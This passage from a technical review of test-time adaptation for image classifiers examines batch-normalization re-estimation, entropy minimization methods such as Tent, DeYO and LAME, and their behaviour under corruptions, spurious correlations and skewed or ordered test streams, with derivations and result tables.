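The risk of disturbing the classes seems greatest in deep layers. *Few-Shot Adaptation of Pre-Trained Networks for Domain Shift* (2022) cites earlier findings that channel means and standard deviations differ mainly between domains in shallow layers, but mainly between classes in deep ones. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) altered the style statistics of images at different depths of a ResNet to judge how far to trust its predictions. The choice among the first three blocks made little difference, but using the fourth made the confidence estimates much worse, which the paper attributes to the content that deeper layers encode. Re-estimating the mean may therefore remove a color cast in a shallow layer but part of the evidence for a class in a deep one. Burns and Steinhardt's tests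 with a changed class mix support this, since leaving the deepest statistics unchanged prevented most of the damage.

### Do natural shifts move the statistics?

Yu and colleagues conjecture, without measurements, that natural shifts barely change the means and variances. Other papers have measured related quantities.

Schneider and colleagues use a version of the Wasserstein distance, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. For one channel with stored statistics μₛ and σₛ and test statistics μₜ and σₜ, its square is

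D² = ((μₜ − μₛ) / σₛ)² + (1 − σₜ / σₛ)²

In the haze example, the mean moves from 0.5 to 0.55 and the standard deviation from 0.2 to 0.1, so D² is 0.0625 + 0.25 and D is about 0.56. Averaged over all layers of a ResNet-50, this distance rises with the error on ImageNet-C, almost linearly within each family of corruptions. It also predicts the error that remains after adaptation, so re-estimating the statistics doesn't fully repair the damage from the corruptions that shift them most. The distance is largest in early and late layers. Schneider and colleagues take the large distance in late layers as a sign that ImageNet-C also contains some higher-level shift, which makes the difference between it and the natural sets less clear. They don't report the distance for any natural shift.

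*From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) compares natural and synthetic shifts using the cosine distance between features rather than BN statistics. At an intermediate block, the distance from the training data is 0.0366 for ImageNet-R and 0.0735 for ImageNet-C at severity 5. At the final layer, the distances are 0.3440 and 0.3829. The renditions in ImageNet-R thus move the intermediate features about half as far as the corruptions in ImageNet-C do, and the final features about 90% as far. The paper classes ImageNet-V2 as a much smaller shift.

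These figures fit Yu and colleagues' conjecture for ImageNet-V2 but not for ImageNet-R, at least near the output. They call for caution because feature distance is a poor guide to lost accuracy. At the intermediate block, the distance for ImageNet-C grows only from 0.0710 at severity 1 to 0.0735 at severity 5, yet a ResNet-50 classifies 39.2% of the images correctly on average over the five severities and only 18.2% at severity 5. None of these papers tests the conjecture directly by comparing BN means and variances for corruptions and natural shifts in the same network.

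### Slides, drawings and weather

The 18-point gain on hospital slides fits the hypothesis even though the shift is natural, because differences in staining are the kind of uniform change the hypothesis describes. Schneider and colleagues cite earlier work by Bug and colleagues that found adaptive normalization useful for removing such differences between tissue images.

The hypothesis is harder to apply to drawings. BN adaptation gains about 12 points on PACS, which fits the hypothesis insofar as each domain has one style and each batch comes from one domain. In Yu and colleagues' results on DomainNet126, it gains 6.3 points when a model trained on paintings is tested on sketches, but only 1.0 when the model was trained on clip art. This also roughly fits, because clip art already has the flat areas and hard outlines of a sketch, whereas a painting differs from a sketch in color and texture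 everywhere. But Office-Home also has one style per domain, and BN adaptation gains nothing there on average. The hypothesis doesn't predict which changes of style will count as low-level for a given network.

For the same type of ResNet-50, Schneider and colleagues gain 3.9 points on ImageNet-R from new statistics alone, while Rusak and colleagues gain 9.7 with robust pseudo-labeling added. On ImageNet-C, new statistics lower the mCE by 14.5 points and the full method lowers it by 26.2. Re-estimation therefore accounts for roughly 40% of the improvement on renditions and 55% on corruptions. Learning from predictions as well narrows the gap between the two kinds of shift but doesn't close it.

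If BN adaptation works mainly by correcting texture, a network that relies less on texture should benefit less from it. Schneider and colleagues test a ResNet-50 trained on stylized images, which pushes it to rely more on shape. As expected, it gains less on ImageNet-C than the standard ResNet-50 (7.9 points compared with 11.5). On ImageNet-R, however, it gains slightly more (4.4 points compared with 3.9), so texture correction can't fully explain the gains on renditions.

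Weather corruptions gain about 10 points in Schneider and colleagues' tests, compared with 15 for noise. Snow and fog are uneven across an image and can hide parts of it, which violates the condition that the change be similar everywhere. But the unadapted network also makes fewer mistakes on weather, and adaptation removes nearly the same share of errors in both cases, at 19% and 20%. The result for blur is harder to explain by unevenness, because blur affects all positions in much the same way and still gains the least, with 14% of errors removed. This is presumably because it destroys detail that rescaling cannot recover.

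A large gain requires a shift that new statistics can undo and that the network can't already handle. Brightening an image meets the first condition because it is close to adding a constant to every pixel, yet *Dynamic Batch Norm Statistics Update for Natural Robustness* (2023) finds that brightness and JPEG compression gain least from new statistics on CIFAR-10-C. *Label Shift Adapter for Test-Time Adaptation under Covariate and Label Shifts* (2023) reports that new statistics lower accuracy on brightness from 69.9% to 59.1% but raise it on reduced contrast, another nearly linear change, from 21.2% to 54.9%. Those averages include streams with skewed class frequencies, which hurt BN adaptation, so the difference between the two corruptions matters more than the results for either one. The source model already copes fairly well with bright images but fails on low-contrast ones.

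The hypothesis fails most clearly on RxRx1, where the shift is a technical difference between laboratory runs but BN adaptation still loses 9.9 points. The augmentation finding gives some support to the earlier suggestion that mixed training batches are the cause, because in that case too the stored statistics came from a mixture that the test images lacked.

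## When does a more confident model stop being a more accurate one?

For a ResNet-50, new normalization statistics account for about half of the gain from robust pseudo-labeling. The rest comes from gradient steps that make the model more confident in its own predictions. Wang and colleagues based Tent on the observation that a network is right more often on images where its predictions have low entropy. But this pattern across images doesn't imply that lowering the entropy of the prediction for one image makes that prediction right.

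### What a step does to a single image

A classifier gives each class k a score z_k, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_i). Raising z_k by a small amount raises p_k at the rate p_k(1 − p_k) and lowers every other p_i at the rate p_i · p_k. The gradient of the entropy is therefore

∂H/∂z_k = −p_k(ln p_k + 1) + p_k · Σ p_i(ln p_i + 1)

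Since Σ p_i ln p_i = −H and the probabilities sum to 1, this reduces to

∂H/∂z_k = −p_k(ln p_k + H)

A gradient descent step on the entropy H, with learning rate η, adds η · p_k(ln p_k + H) to the logit of class k, where p_k is the predicted probability of that class. With probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.90, and the three logits change by +0.23η, −0.09η and −0.14η.

A gradient step that lowers the entropy H by changing the logits directly can never change which class is on top, so a wrong answer stays wrong however many steps follow. The step changes each logit in proportion to p_k(ln p_k + H), where H is the probability-weighted average of −ln p_i. The top class has the smallest −ln p, which can't exceed this average, so its logit never falls. For any other class, the logit falls if ln p_k + H is negative. If ln p_k + H is positive, both it and p_k are at most as large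 as they are for the top class, so the logit rises by no more than the top one does.

Tent, however, changes the scales γ and shifts β, which all images and all classes share. A change in γ that raises one image's top logit also moves the logits of every later image. Because Tent returns its predictions for a batch before it updates, those later images are the only ones that can gain or lose from the step. (On a second pass, an image's own answer can change too, since each γ affects several of its logits at once.)

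Images also differ in how strongly they affect these shared parameters, and those the model classifies with moderate confidence affect them most. With two classes, the gradient of the entropy with respect to the difference a between the logits has size |a| · p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the predicted class. It is zero at 50% confidence, peaks at about 82%, and falls to a third of its peak at 98%.

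### Two images with the same confidence

Entropy minimization can help if the classes form separate clusters in the network's features. A decision boundary that cuts through a cluster makes predictions for many images uncertain, so lowering entropy tends to move the boundary into a gap between clusters. Accuracy rises if that gap separates the true classes and falls if it separates something else, such as backgrounds.

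A classifier with two features can show both outcomes. It tells waterbirds from landbirds by the score a = w₁ · shape + w₂ · background, where positive feature values suggest a waterbird and both weights start at 1. An entropy step on one image adds η · C · ŷ · v to the weights, where v holds the image's two feature values, ŷ is +1 or −1 according to the predicted class, and C = |a| · p(1 − p). In each case below, the model takes one step with η = 1 on an image it classifies with high confidence, then classifies another image on which its confidence is low.

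| Case | Image | Shape | Background | True class | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | Confident | 2 | 0 | Waterbird | 2.00 | 2.84 |
| Confident and right | Doubtful | 1 | −1.2 | Waterbird | −0.20 | 0.22 |
| Confident and wrong | Confident | −0.5 | 2.5 | Landbird | 2.00 | 3.36 |
| Confident and wrong | Doubtful | 1.2 | −1 | Waterbird | 0.20 | −0.45 |

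Both confident images start with a score of 2, which means 88% confidence and the same entropy. The waterbird gets its score from its shape, so the step raises the shape weight from 1 to 1.42 and corrects the doubtful image. The landbird gets its score from the water behind it, so the step on that image raises the background weight to 1.52 and lowers the shape weight to 0.90. The model then misclassifies a waterbird it had classified correctly. Both steps make the confident prediction more confident, so entropy can't be used to tell which step helped.

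Lee, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation*, turn this into a general condition for linear classifiers. They call an image harmful if training on it narrows the gap between the average scores of the two classes. With m₊ and m₋ as the average feature values of the two classes in the test data, an image is harmful when

ŷ · v · (m₊ − m₋) < 0

Suppose the two kinds of bird differ by 2 in average shape and not at all in background. The product is then 4 for the confident waterbird and −1 for the confident landbird. A TTA method can't calculate this product because it doesn't have the true class averages.

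### Gains from images that the model gets wrong

A model can learn a lot from its wrong predictions on corrupted images, even though the example suggests that they are the danger. Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) showed this with an experiment in *The Entropy Enigma*. They split ImageNet images with Gaussian noise at severity 3 into an adaptation set and a held-out set. For each of seven values of k from 1 to 50, they made a copy of the adaptation set without the images whose true class was among the model's top k guesses. They then ran Tent on each copy for 1,000 steps and measured accuracy on the held-out images.

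With the full set, accuracy rose by 12.4 points. With k = 1, which removed every image the model classified correctly at the start, accuracy still rose by 10.5 points. With k = 10, which removed every image whose true class was among the model's ten best guesses, it rose by 7.9 points. The images removed at k = 1 made up 45% of the set and had an average entropy of 1.85, compared with 2.84 for the whole set. An entropy filter such as EATA's would favour most of them.

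Wrong pseudo-labels alone don't rule out a gain, so they may not fully explain the ResNet-50's failure on ImageNet-A, which Rusak and colleagues linked to them. A more likely reason for the different results is that the noisy images all have the same disturbance, so a change in γ and β that makes one of them clearer to the network also helps with the others, whatever class the network assigned to it. The hard photographs in ImageNet-A have no such disturbance in common. The comparison isn't exact, because Press and colleagues scored noisy images that included ones the model could already classify, while every image in ImageNet-A is a known failure.

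In an ablation by Lee and colleagues, the choice of images also mattered little on corruptions. On ImageNet-C at severity 5, plain Tent reached 43.1%, and dropping the high-entropy images raised this to only 44.3%.

### Clusters that tighten and then drift

Press and colleagues explain the gains by analyzing the network's embeddings, the feature vectors passed to its final layer. They ran Tent on a ResNet-50 for up to 50,000 steps on three sets of synthetically corrupted images, ImageNet-C and the later ImageNet-C̄ and ImageNet-3DCC. They restricted the analysis to 16 broad classes, which cover about a fifth of the images, and sorted the embeddings into 16 clusters with k-means, which uses no labels.

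The silhouette score measures how compact and separate the clusters are. For one embedding, let d₁ be its average distance to the other members of its own cluster and d₂ its average distance to the nearest other cluster. Its score is

s = (d₂ − d₁) / max(d₁, d₂)

and values near 1 mean tight, well-separated clusters. The shift distance measures whether the clusters are in the right place. Press and colleagues pair each cluster centre with the average embedding of one class of clean ImageNet validation images, choose the pairing with the smallest total distance, and report the average distance within pairs.

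In the first phase, accuracy rises and the clusters tighten, while the shift distance hardly changes and sometimes shrinks. Datasets whose silhouette score improves more tend to gain more accuracy (correlation 0.70). In the second phase, accuracy falls even though the silhouette score still improves, as it does in over 98% of cases across both phases. The clusters move away from the clean class averages, and the further they move, the more accuracy falls (correlation −0.79).

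Tent leaves the final layer unchanged, and that layer learned its boundaries from embeddings of clean images. Pulling noisy images into tight groups near those embeddings moves them away from the boundaries. But the entropy of the predictions never reaches exactly zero, so the gradient keeps spreading the groups apart after this has stopped improving accuracy. Neither the entropy nor the tightness of the groups shows when that point has been reached.

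The account has some gaps. Press and colleagues define the phases by whether accuracy rises or falls, so they need labels to tell which phase a model is in. Computing the shift distance requires images from the original distribution, which aren't available in fully test-time adaptation. They offer a substitute that estimates accuracy from how many predictions change during adaptation. The number of steps before accuracy starts to fall varies with the data. The two correlations don't establish that the drift causes the loss of accuracy.

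They also measured the phases only on corruptions, so applying their account to natural shifts is an extrapolation. Since k-means ignores labels, a tight cluster need not match an object class. In Rusak and colleagues' tests, a ResNet-50 often labeled clip art and paintings "comic book". Entropy minimization on such images could tighten a cluster of comic-book-like pictures and raise the silhouette score from the first step without bringing the objects closer to their classes. An earlier turning point on natural shifts would also fit Yu and colleagues' results, in which running Tent for ten passes instead of one raised accuracy on ImageNet-C but lowered it on DomainNet126.

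### Confidence that rests on the background

In Waterbirds and ColoredMNIST, a feature that predicts the class in the training data is no longer a reliable guide to it in the test data. In the version of Waterbirds that Lee and colleagues use, 95% of the training waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land, but bird and background are unrelated in the test data. In ColoredMNIST, color agrees with the class on 80% of the training digits but only 10% of the test digits. Zhao and colleagues call this kind of change an attribute-relationship shift.

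On Waterbirds, low entropy can signal an error. Lee and colleagues took the combination of bird and background on which their model does worst, divided its images into four groups by entropy, and found that the model was least accurate on the lowest-entropy group. Heat maps of the image regions behind each prediction showed that confident correct predictions mostly relied on the bird, while confident wrong ones relied more on the background. On these images, a method that favors low entropy would learn most from the predictions that are least likely to be correct.

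This outcome isn't inevitable in theory. Lee and colleagues cite a proof by Chen and colleagues that, in one setting, training a model on its own predictions makes it stop using a misleading feature. The proof requires an accurate source model and test data in which the feature is no longer related to the class, conditions that Lee and colleagues consider impractical. ColoredMNIST clearly doesn't meet them, because color in its test data predicts the wrong class.

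In tests from the paper that proposes DeYO (last row), most existing methods lower worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by about ten points while leaving average accuracy almost unchanged. A group here is one combination of class and misleading clue.

| Method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | ColoredMNIST, average | ColoredMNIST, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 83.2% | 64.9% | 63.4% | 20.1% |
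| Tent | 83.0% | 54.1% | 57.1% | 9.8% |
| EATA | 82.4% | 52.4% | 60.8% | 18.0% |
| SAR | 82.6% | 53.4% | 58.4% | 12.4% |
| MEMO | 82.3% | 50.5% | 63.8% | 6.2% |
| DeYO | 87.4% | 73.9% | 78.2% | 67.4% |

Most of Tent's loss on Waterbirds may come from switching to test-batch statistics rather than from minimizing entropy. BN adaptation makes the same switch without minimizing entropy, and it lowers worst-group accuracy by 9.0 points in Zhao and colleagues' TTAB benchmark. Tent loses a similar 10.8 points in Lee and colleagues' table, which does not include BN adaptation.

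In TTAB, online Tent with oracle model selection improves worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 4.9 points over the source model. Some of the models Tent produces during adaptation are evidently better than the source model, but low entropy doesn't identify them. On ColoredMNIST, every method in TTAB does worse than guessing, even with oracle selection.

### Scrambling the object

DeYO (short for "Destroy Your Object") adds a check on what a confident prediction depends on. Lee and colleagues reason that an object's shape should indicate its class in both training and test data, unlike color or background. DeYO handles each test image as follows:

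1. It computes the prediction and its entropy, and skips the image if the entropy is above a threshold.
2. It cuts the image into a grid of patches, shuffles them and runs the network again. Local colors and textures survive, but the object's outline doesn't. A 4 × 4 grid worked best.
3. It measures how far the probability of the originally predicted class falls, and skips the image if the fall is too small.
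4. It minimizes entropy on the remaining images, updating only the normalization parameters. Images with lower entropy and a larger fall get more weight.

Suppose a model gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.95. If shuffling lowers this by only 0.02, to 0.93, that suggests the prediction rested on the water. A fall of 0.65, to 0.30, indicates that the bird's shape mattered.

The shuffling test has a large effect where the clue is misleading. DeYO raises worst-group accuracy over the source model by 9.0 points on Waterbirds and by 47.3 points on ColoredMNIST, where it is the only method in the table that beats guessing. On Waterbirds, selecting images by the shuffling test alone works better than combining it with the entropy threshold.

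On corruptions, DeYO adds little to methods that already weight images by entropy. It reaches 48.6% accuracy on ImageNet-C at severity 5, compared with 47.8% for EATA. Its shuffling test still helps identify correct predictions. Among low-entropy images with severe Gaussian noise, the model is right on 49.1% of those that pass the test and 33.5% of those that fail. But about half of the selected images still have wrong labels, which again suggests that a shared disturbance matters more than correct labels.

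Some of DeYO's improvement over Tent may also come from taking larger steps rather than from better selection. On ImageNet-C, DeYO gives an image with an entropy of 1 and a fall of 0.5 a weight of about 7.5, while Tent uses a weight of 1, so DeYO's steps are larger. In the ablation, weighting without any selection raises Tent's accuracy from 43.1% to 47.1%.

The results on misleading clues depend partly on the source model. Before adaptation, Lee and colleagues' network classifies 63.4% of the ColoredMNIST test digits correctly, while the one in TTAB classifies only 14.4% correctly. Since color agrees with the class on just 10% of the test digits, Lee and colleagues' network must already have relied partly on shape. The shuffling test would find few predictions worth keeping from a network that uses color almost exclusively.

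The settings also differ between datasets. The required fall is 0.3 on ImageNet-C and 0.5 on the two biased sets, where it is enough to switch a near-certain prediction from one of two classes to the other. Lee and colleagues also switch off the entropy threshold on ColoredMNIST and use five times the usual learning rate on Waterbirds. Someone adapting a model in the field would have to know in advance that the data contain this kind of shift and that shape is the reliable clue. Relying on shape is plausible for birds and digits but less so for stained tissue or land use in satellite images, where texture can define the class.

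### One entropy, several models

*Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (Shamsi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) attributes the problem to the objective itself. A learning problem is underspecified if several different solutions satisfy its objective equally well. With two classes, logit differences of a and −a give the same entropy. With more classes, reshuffling the probabilities among the classes leaves the entropy unchanged. Two adapted models can therefore be equally confident on every test image but predict different classes for many of them.

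This proves that such models can exist if the network is flexible enough, but it doesn't prove that adaptation reaches them. Adaptation starts from the source model, whose predictions already favour some answers over others, and changes only the normalization parameters.

A more confident model is not always more accurate. Shamsi and colleagues ran DeYO with five random seeds on ImageNet-C images with zoom blur at severity 5, adapting to one image at a time. The final entropies were almost identical, between 0.241 and 0.249, but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. The most accurate run had an entropy of 0.247 and the least accurate 0.249, so choosing the run with the lowest entropy would not have found the best model.

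Zoom blur is an extreme case, however, and runs that start from the same source model usually reach similar accuracy. In the same study, DeYO's accuracy with a vision transformer varies across seeds by 4.8 points on zoom blur, but by at most 1.7 on any other corruption and by no more than 0.3 on 11 of the 15.

One remedy is to adapt three copies of the normalization parameters at once and combine their predictions. An extra loss term keeps the copies from converging on the same solution. In the version that does best in most tests, this term penalizes similarity in how the copies' entropy would respond to small changes in the input pixels. (The paper's formula has a minus sign that would reward similarity, presumably by mistake, since the text describes a penalty.) Running three copies takes about three times as much computation as running one.

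Like the shuffling test, using three copies adds no information about the correct labels, but it reduces the risk of relying on one bad run. With a ResNet-50 that uses group normalization, again adapting to one image at a time, it raises DeYO's average accuracy on ImageNet-C from 44.4% to 46.9%. Nearly two thirds of that gain comes from fog, where accuracy rises from 35.1% to 58.9%. The average gain on the other 14 corruptions is about one point.

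It also doesn't always outperform other methods. When Shamsi and colleagues mix all 15 corruptions together, SAR reaches 38.1% with this network and their best version reaches 34.4%, even though they claim an improvement over the best existing method. They report 31.4% for DeYO in that test, whereas Lee and colleagues report 38.6% for what appears to be the same setting.

### How far the repairs reach beyond corruptions

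Shamsi and colleagues also test these methods on renditions, on the two biased sets, and on VisDA-2021, which draws on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. The table gives average accuracy. The first three rows use the ResNet-50 with group normalization and one image at a time. The last two use networks with batch normalization and batches of 64.

| Test set | SAR | DeYO | Three diversified copies |
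|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, severity 5 | 35.8% | 44.4% | 46.9% |
| ImageNet-R | 43.1% | 46.7% | 51.3% |
| VisDA-2021 | 43.9% | 45.4% | 48.5% |
| Waterbirds | 83.2% | 86.5% | 89.2% |
| ColoredMNIST | 57.3% | 76.9% | 81.3% |

DeYO leads SAR by 8.6 points on corruptions but by only 3.6 on renditions and 1.5 on VisDA-2021. The smaller lead on renditions is a little surprising, because renditions mostly keep an object's shape, which should suit the shuffling test. One possible reason is that the test can only select predictions that already depend on shape, and ImageNet networks often rely on texture.

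The gains from using three copies follow the opposite pattern, adding 4.6 points to DeYO's accuracy on renditions and 3.1 on VisDA-2021, compared with 2.5 on corruptions. Combining three adapted copies without the extra loss term accounts for 2.1 of the 4.6 points on renditions. If these results hold up, single runs of entropy minimization fall further short of achievable accuracy on drawings than on most kinds of noise and blur.

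Shamsi and colleagues give no source accuracy for the four sets other than ImageNet-C, so their results rank the methods but don't show how much any of them gains on renditions. For the two biased sets, Waterbirds and ColoredMNIST, Lee and colleagues' source models are a rough substitute, because both papers use the same types of network and Shamsi and colleagues' scores for DeYO are within 1.4 points of those Lee and colleagues reported. Compared with those source models, the three copies gain about 6 points on Waterbirds and 18 on ColoredMNIST. These are average gains, which can hide losses in some groups. On Waterbirds, Tent's average accuracy stayed within a quarter of a point of the source model's, but its accuracy on the worst group fell by almost 11 points.

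## What happens when test images do not arrive shuffled and balanced?

Most gains on corruption benchmarks are measured on shuffled streams in which every class is equally common. Cameras in use rarely produce such streams. A herd of deer can fill hundreds of consecutive pictures from a wildlife camera, and a car can pass through several kinds of weather before anyone restarts its model. The order of the images alone can determine whether adaptation helps. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, BN adaptation lowered CIFAR-10-C error by 16.8 points when the images were shuffled, but raised it by 35.6 points when neighbouring images tended to share a class.

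### When one class becomes more common

Burns and Steinhardt explain the damage from label shift using an example with a single feature, x. It is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of −2 for class −1 and +2 for class +1. The two classes are equally common in training, so the overall mean is 0. The classifier predicts the class from the sign of x and is wrong about 2% of the time.

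Now the share of class −1 rises from 1/2 to 7/8, while each class looks exactly as it did before. The classifier would still be wrong about 2% of the time if nobody adapted it. But the mean of the test data has moved:

7/8 · (−2) + 1/8 · 2 = −1.5

BN adaptation restores the old mean of 0 by adding 1.5 to every value. This moves the centre of class −1 from −2 to −0.5, so about 31% of its images land on the wrong side of the boundary. The centre of class +1 moves to 3.5, so its images are almost never misclassified. The overall error is therefore 7/8 of 31%, or about 27%. A classifier that always predicted −1 would be wrong only 12.5% of the time. Restoring the variance as well does not change the error here, because it only stretches the values around 0, where the boundary lies.

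If class −1 makes up a share π of the test images, re-centring moves its mean to −4(1 − π). With π = 1/2 that is −2, as in training. As π approaches 1, the mean of the class approaches the decision boundary, and the share of its images that the classifier gets wrong approaches half. This imbalance can't be distinguished from a real shift by the overall mean alone. At π = 7/8 the overall mean is −1.5, which is also what haze would produce if it lowered every value in a balanced set by 1.5. Adding 1.5 to every value is the right correction only for the haze.

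Burns and Steinhardt tested this on CIFAR-10-C by keeping only images from the first few classes, while the network could still predict any of the ten. BN adaptation's accuracy fell as they removed classes, from 83.6% on the full set to below 50% with one class left.

The damage comes mostly from the deep layers, where a channel's mean depends most on which classes are present. In a network with 37 batch normalization (BN) layers, accuracy stayed high even with one class when the last 16 BN layers kept their stored statistics. Keeping the stored statistics in the first layers instead didn't help.

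A skewed class mix in the test data does less harm when the model was trained on the same mix. Zhao and colleagues trained the final layer of a network on a skewed mix of classes and tested it on CIFAR-10-C. BN adaptation lowered the error from 12.6% to 7.9% when the test data had the same mix. It raised the error from 96.5% to 98.4% when the test data was skewed differently, though the classifier was already useless before adaptation.

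### The same images in another order

TTAB, the benchmark of Zhao and colleagues, separates label shift from corruption. One test uses ordinary CIFAR-10 images, with class shares drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random proportions whose parameter α controls the skew. At α = 0.01, one class usually gets almost all the images, while at α = 1 the shares are uneven but most classes are present. A second test orders CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C images at severity 5 so that neighbouring images are correlated. Gong and colleagues introduced this kind of stream in *NOTE* (2022), along with a method of the same name meant to handle it.

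The table gives error rates. Tent, SHOT and NOTE run online, and MEMO is episodic.

| Method | CIFAR-10, α = 0.01 | CIFAR-10, α = 1 | CIFAR-10-C, shuffled | CIFAR-10-C, correlated | ImageNet-C, shuffled | ImageNet-C, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 7.8% | 6.5% | 44.3% | 44.3% | 82.4% | 82.4% |
| BN adaptation | 77.8% | 18.2% | 27.5% | 79.9% | 72.3% | 96.3% |
| Tent | 76.3% | 16.2% | 21.7% | 79.6% | 61.9% | 97.5% |
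| SHOT | 39.1% | 10.7% | 21.0% | 51.2% | 62.4% | 93.5% |
| T3A | 15.9% | 7.2% | 40.3% | 43.2% | 83.1% | 82.2% |
| NOTE | 9.0% | 6.4% | 24.0% | 25.7% | 69.8% | 72.2% |
| MEMO | 0.1% | 4.5% | 38.1% | 12.7% | 81.3% | 70.7% |

Uncorrupted CIFAR-10 leaves almost nothing for new statistics to correct, yet BN adaptation increases the error tenfold under strong label shift. Tent does nearly as badly, even though the evaluator uses the true labels to pick its best version for each batch. As on CIFAR-10.1, the switch to test-batch statistics must cause most of the added error. By contrast, most of SHOT's added error builds up from batch to batch. Its error under strong label shift is 10.1% when it restarts after every batch and 39.1% when it carries its changes forward.

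MEMO's strong results depend on oracle selection. In TTAB, MEMO sums the gradients from all images in a batch before it updates the parameters. If nearly all of those images belong to one class, lowering entropy tends to push the model towards predicting that class for every image. Such a model would be useless on the next batch, but it scores almost 100% on this one, so an evaluator with the labels will select it. This would explain how MEMO reaches an error of 0.1% under strong label shift, far below the source model's 7.8%.

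Results on CIFAR-100 with α = 1 fit this explanation. Episodic MEMO lowers the error from 31.2% to 28.3%, but the online version, which carries its parameters into the next batch, raises it to 32.1%. Zhao and colleagues credit MEMO's results on correlated streams to its focus on individual images, and add that these results show the need for proper model selection.

### Correcting the predictions

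Entropy minimization can fail on ordered streams without any visible sign. *Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation* (Boudiaf, Mueller and colleagues, 2022) explains how this happens with two classes, red and green. If the first batches contain only red examples, lowering their entropy moves the decision boundary away from the red cluster. The boundary may move past the green cluster before any green examples arrive, and the model then labels them red with full confidence. In the paper's test on images batched by class, entropy fell at all three learning rates, but accuracy collapsed at two of them.

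Their own method, LAME, never changes the network. It corrects the predicted probabilities within one batch and then forgets the batch:

1. It takes the source model's probability qᵢₖ that image i belongs to class k.
2. It computes a similarity wᵢⱼ between the features of every two images i and j in the batch.
3. It gives each image new probabilities zᵢₖ in proportion to qᵢₖ · exp(Σⱼ wᵢⱼ zⱼₖ), and repeats this until they stop changing.

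The result stays close to the source model's predictions but gives similar images similar labels. Suppose the source model gives a blurred deer 0.45 for "deer" and 0.55 for "horse". The batch contains three similar pictures, each with a similarity of 1/3 to the blurred one and probabilities of 0.9 for deer and 0.1 for horse. Weighting these probabilities by similarity and adding them gives 0.9 for deer and 0.1 for horse. Multiplying 0.45 by e^0.9 gives 1.11, and multiplying 0.55 by e^0.1 gives 0.61. Dividing 1.11 by the total of the two gives a deer probability of about 0.65 after one step.

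This works when similar-looking images in a batch belong to the same class, which is likely in a video. In a shuffled, balanced batch of 64 images from the 1,000 ImageNet classes, an image has only about a 6% chance of sharing its class with any other image in it.

Boudiaf and colleagues choose settings on 12 validation scenarios and keep them for all seven test scenarios. Four test scenarios use shuffled images from ImageNet-C or ImageNet-V2, with either balanced classes or a few common classes and many rare ones. One of the other three presents ImageNet-V2 images class by class, and the remaining two present video frames clip by clip, each from a different collection. A ResNet-50's average accuracy over the seven test scenarios is 52.1% without adaptation, 49.3% with BN adaptation, 49.7% with Tent and 55.7% with LAME.

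LAME helps on the ordered and unbalanced streams but not on shuffled, balanced images, where it loses about half a point at worst. On the three ordered streams, it adds 6.7 points on average and up to 15 on ImageNet-V2. The ImageNet-V2 result is a rare large gain on a natural shift, but it is weak evidence that LAME repairs that shift, because LAME exploits the order of the images and would presumably also gain on the original ImageNet photographs in the same order.

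The loss of accuracy on shuffled data isn't always so small. In Yu and colleagues' benchmark, LAME lowers accuracy on CIFAR-100-C from 53.6% to 32.6%, while it changes accuracy on the other four test sets by less than a point. T3A also fails on the CIFAR-100-C network. Both methods use the network's features to compare images, and this network's features may be a poor guide to class.

### Keeping a balanced memory

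NOTE does change the network, but it tries to keep the order of the stream out of both the statistics and the gradient steps. *NOTE* treats these as separate problems. Normalizing a batch of similar images can remove the content that identifies their class, and the skewed class mix also misdirects objectives such as entropy minimization. The method therefore has two parts:

- Instance-aware batch normalization sets the statistics for each image separately. It starts from the stored values and corrects them only when the image's own statistics are too far away, so the other images in the batch can't distort the result.
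- Prediction-balanced reservoir sampling keeps a small memory of past test images, spread evenly over time and over predicted classes. The model takes its gradient steps on this memory and not on the latest batch.

Because the true classes are unknown, the memory is balanced using the model's predictions, and errors in those predictions can leave it unbalanced. Even so, NOTE's error on CIFAR-10-C rises only from 24.0% on shuffled images to 25.7% on correlated ones. These figures are for a version that Zhao and colleagues modified to run on the same network as the other methods, with ordinary BN layers. NOTE's error on the correlated stream is 21.8% when it uses its own normalization layers and a network trained with them. That version isn't fully test-time adaptation, because it can't adapt an arbitrary model that has already been trained.

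NOTE's stability comes with lower accuracy on shuffled images, where it trails Tent by 2.3 points on CIFAR-10-C and 7.9 points on ImageNet-C, again with oracle selection for both methods. On correlated streams, it leads Tent by 53.9 points on CIFAR-10-C and 25.3 points on ImageNet-C. A user who doesn't know how the images will arrive might reasonably choose NOTE.

NOTE also avoids the increase in error that BN adaptation causes on CIFAR-10.1. NOTE's error there is 12.7%, almost the same as the source model's. On PACS, where new statistics are useful, NOTE is within 0.1 points of BN adaptation.

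Another approach is to estimate the class mix and adjust the predictions to it. *In Search of Lost Online Test-time Adaptation* describes how ROID averages the predicted probabilities over the batch to estimate each class's share p̂, then smooths it to (p̂ + γ) / (1 + γK), where K is the number of classes. With ten classes and an estimated share of 0.8, a γ of 0 leaves the share at 0.8, while a γ of 1 lowers it to 0.16, close to an even share of 0.1. ROID smooths strongly when the batch looks balanced, to avoid favouring a class by chance, and weakly when one class seems to dominate.

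### Small batches

A batch of one image contains only one class, so it combines label shift with noisy estimates. If a channel's average varies from image to image with a standard deviation of s, its average over n independent images has a standard deviation of s/√n. That is s/8 for a batch of 64 and s for a single image, and much of the single-image variation reflects what the image shows.

Yu and colleagues measured the effect of batch size using Schneider and colleagues' method, which blends stored and test statistics to reduce the harm from small batches. On ImageNet-C, the method raises accuracy from 18.2% to 33.7% with batches of 64, but only to 24.1% with single images. On CIFAR-100-C, the gain shrinks from about 11 points to less than 2. Adaptation can therefore still help on corrupted images when batches are very small, but much of the benchmark gain depends on having several dozen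 images with the same corruption at once.

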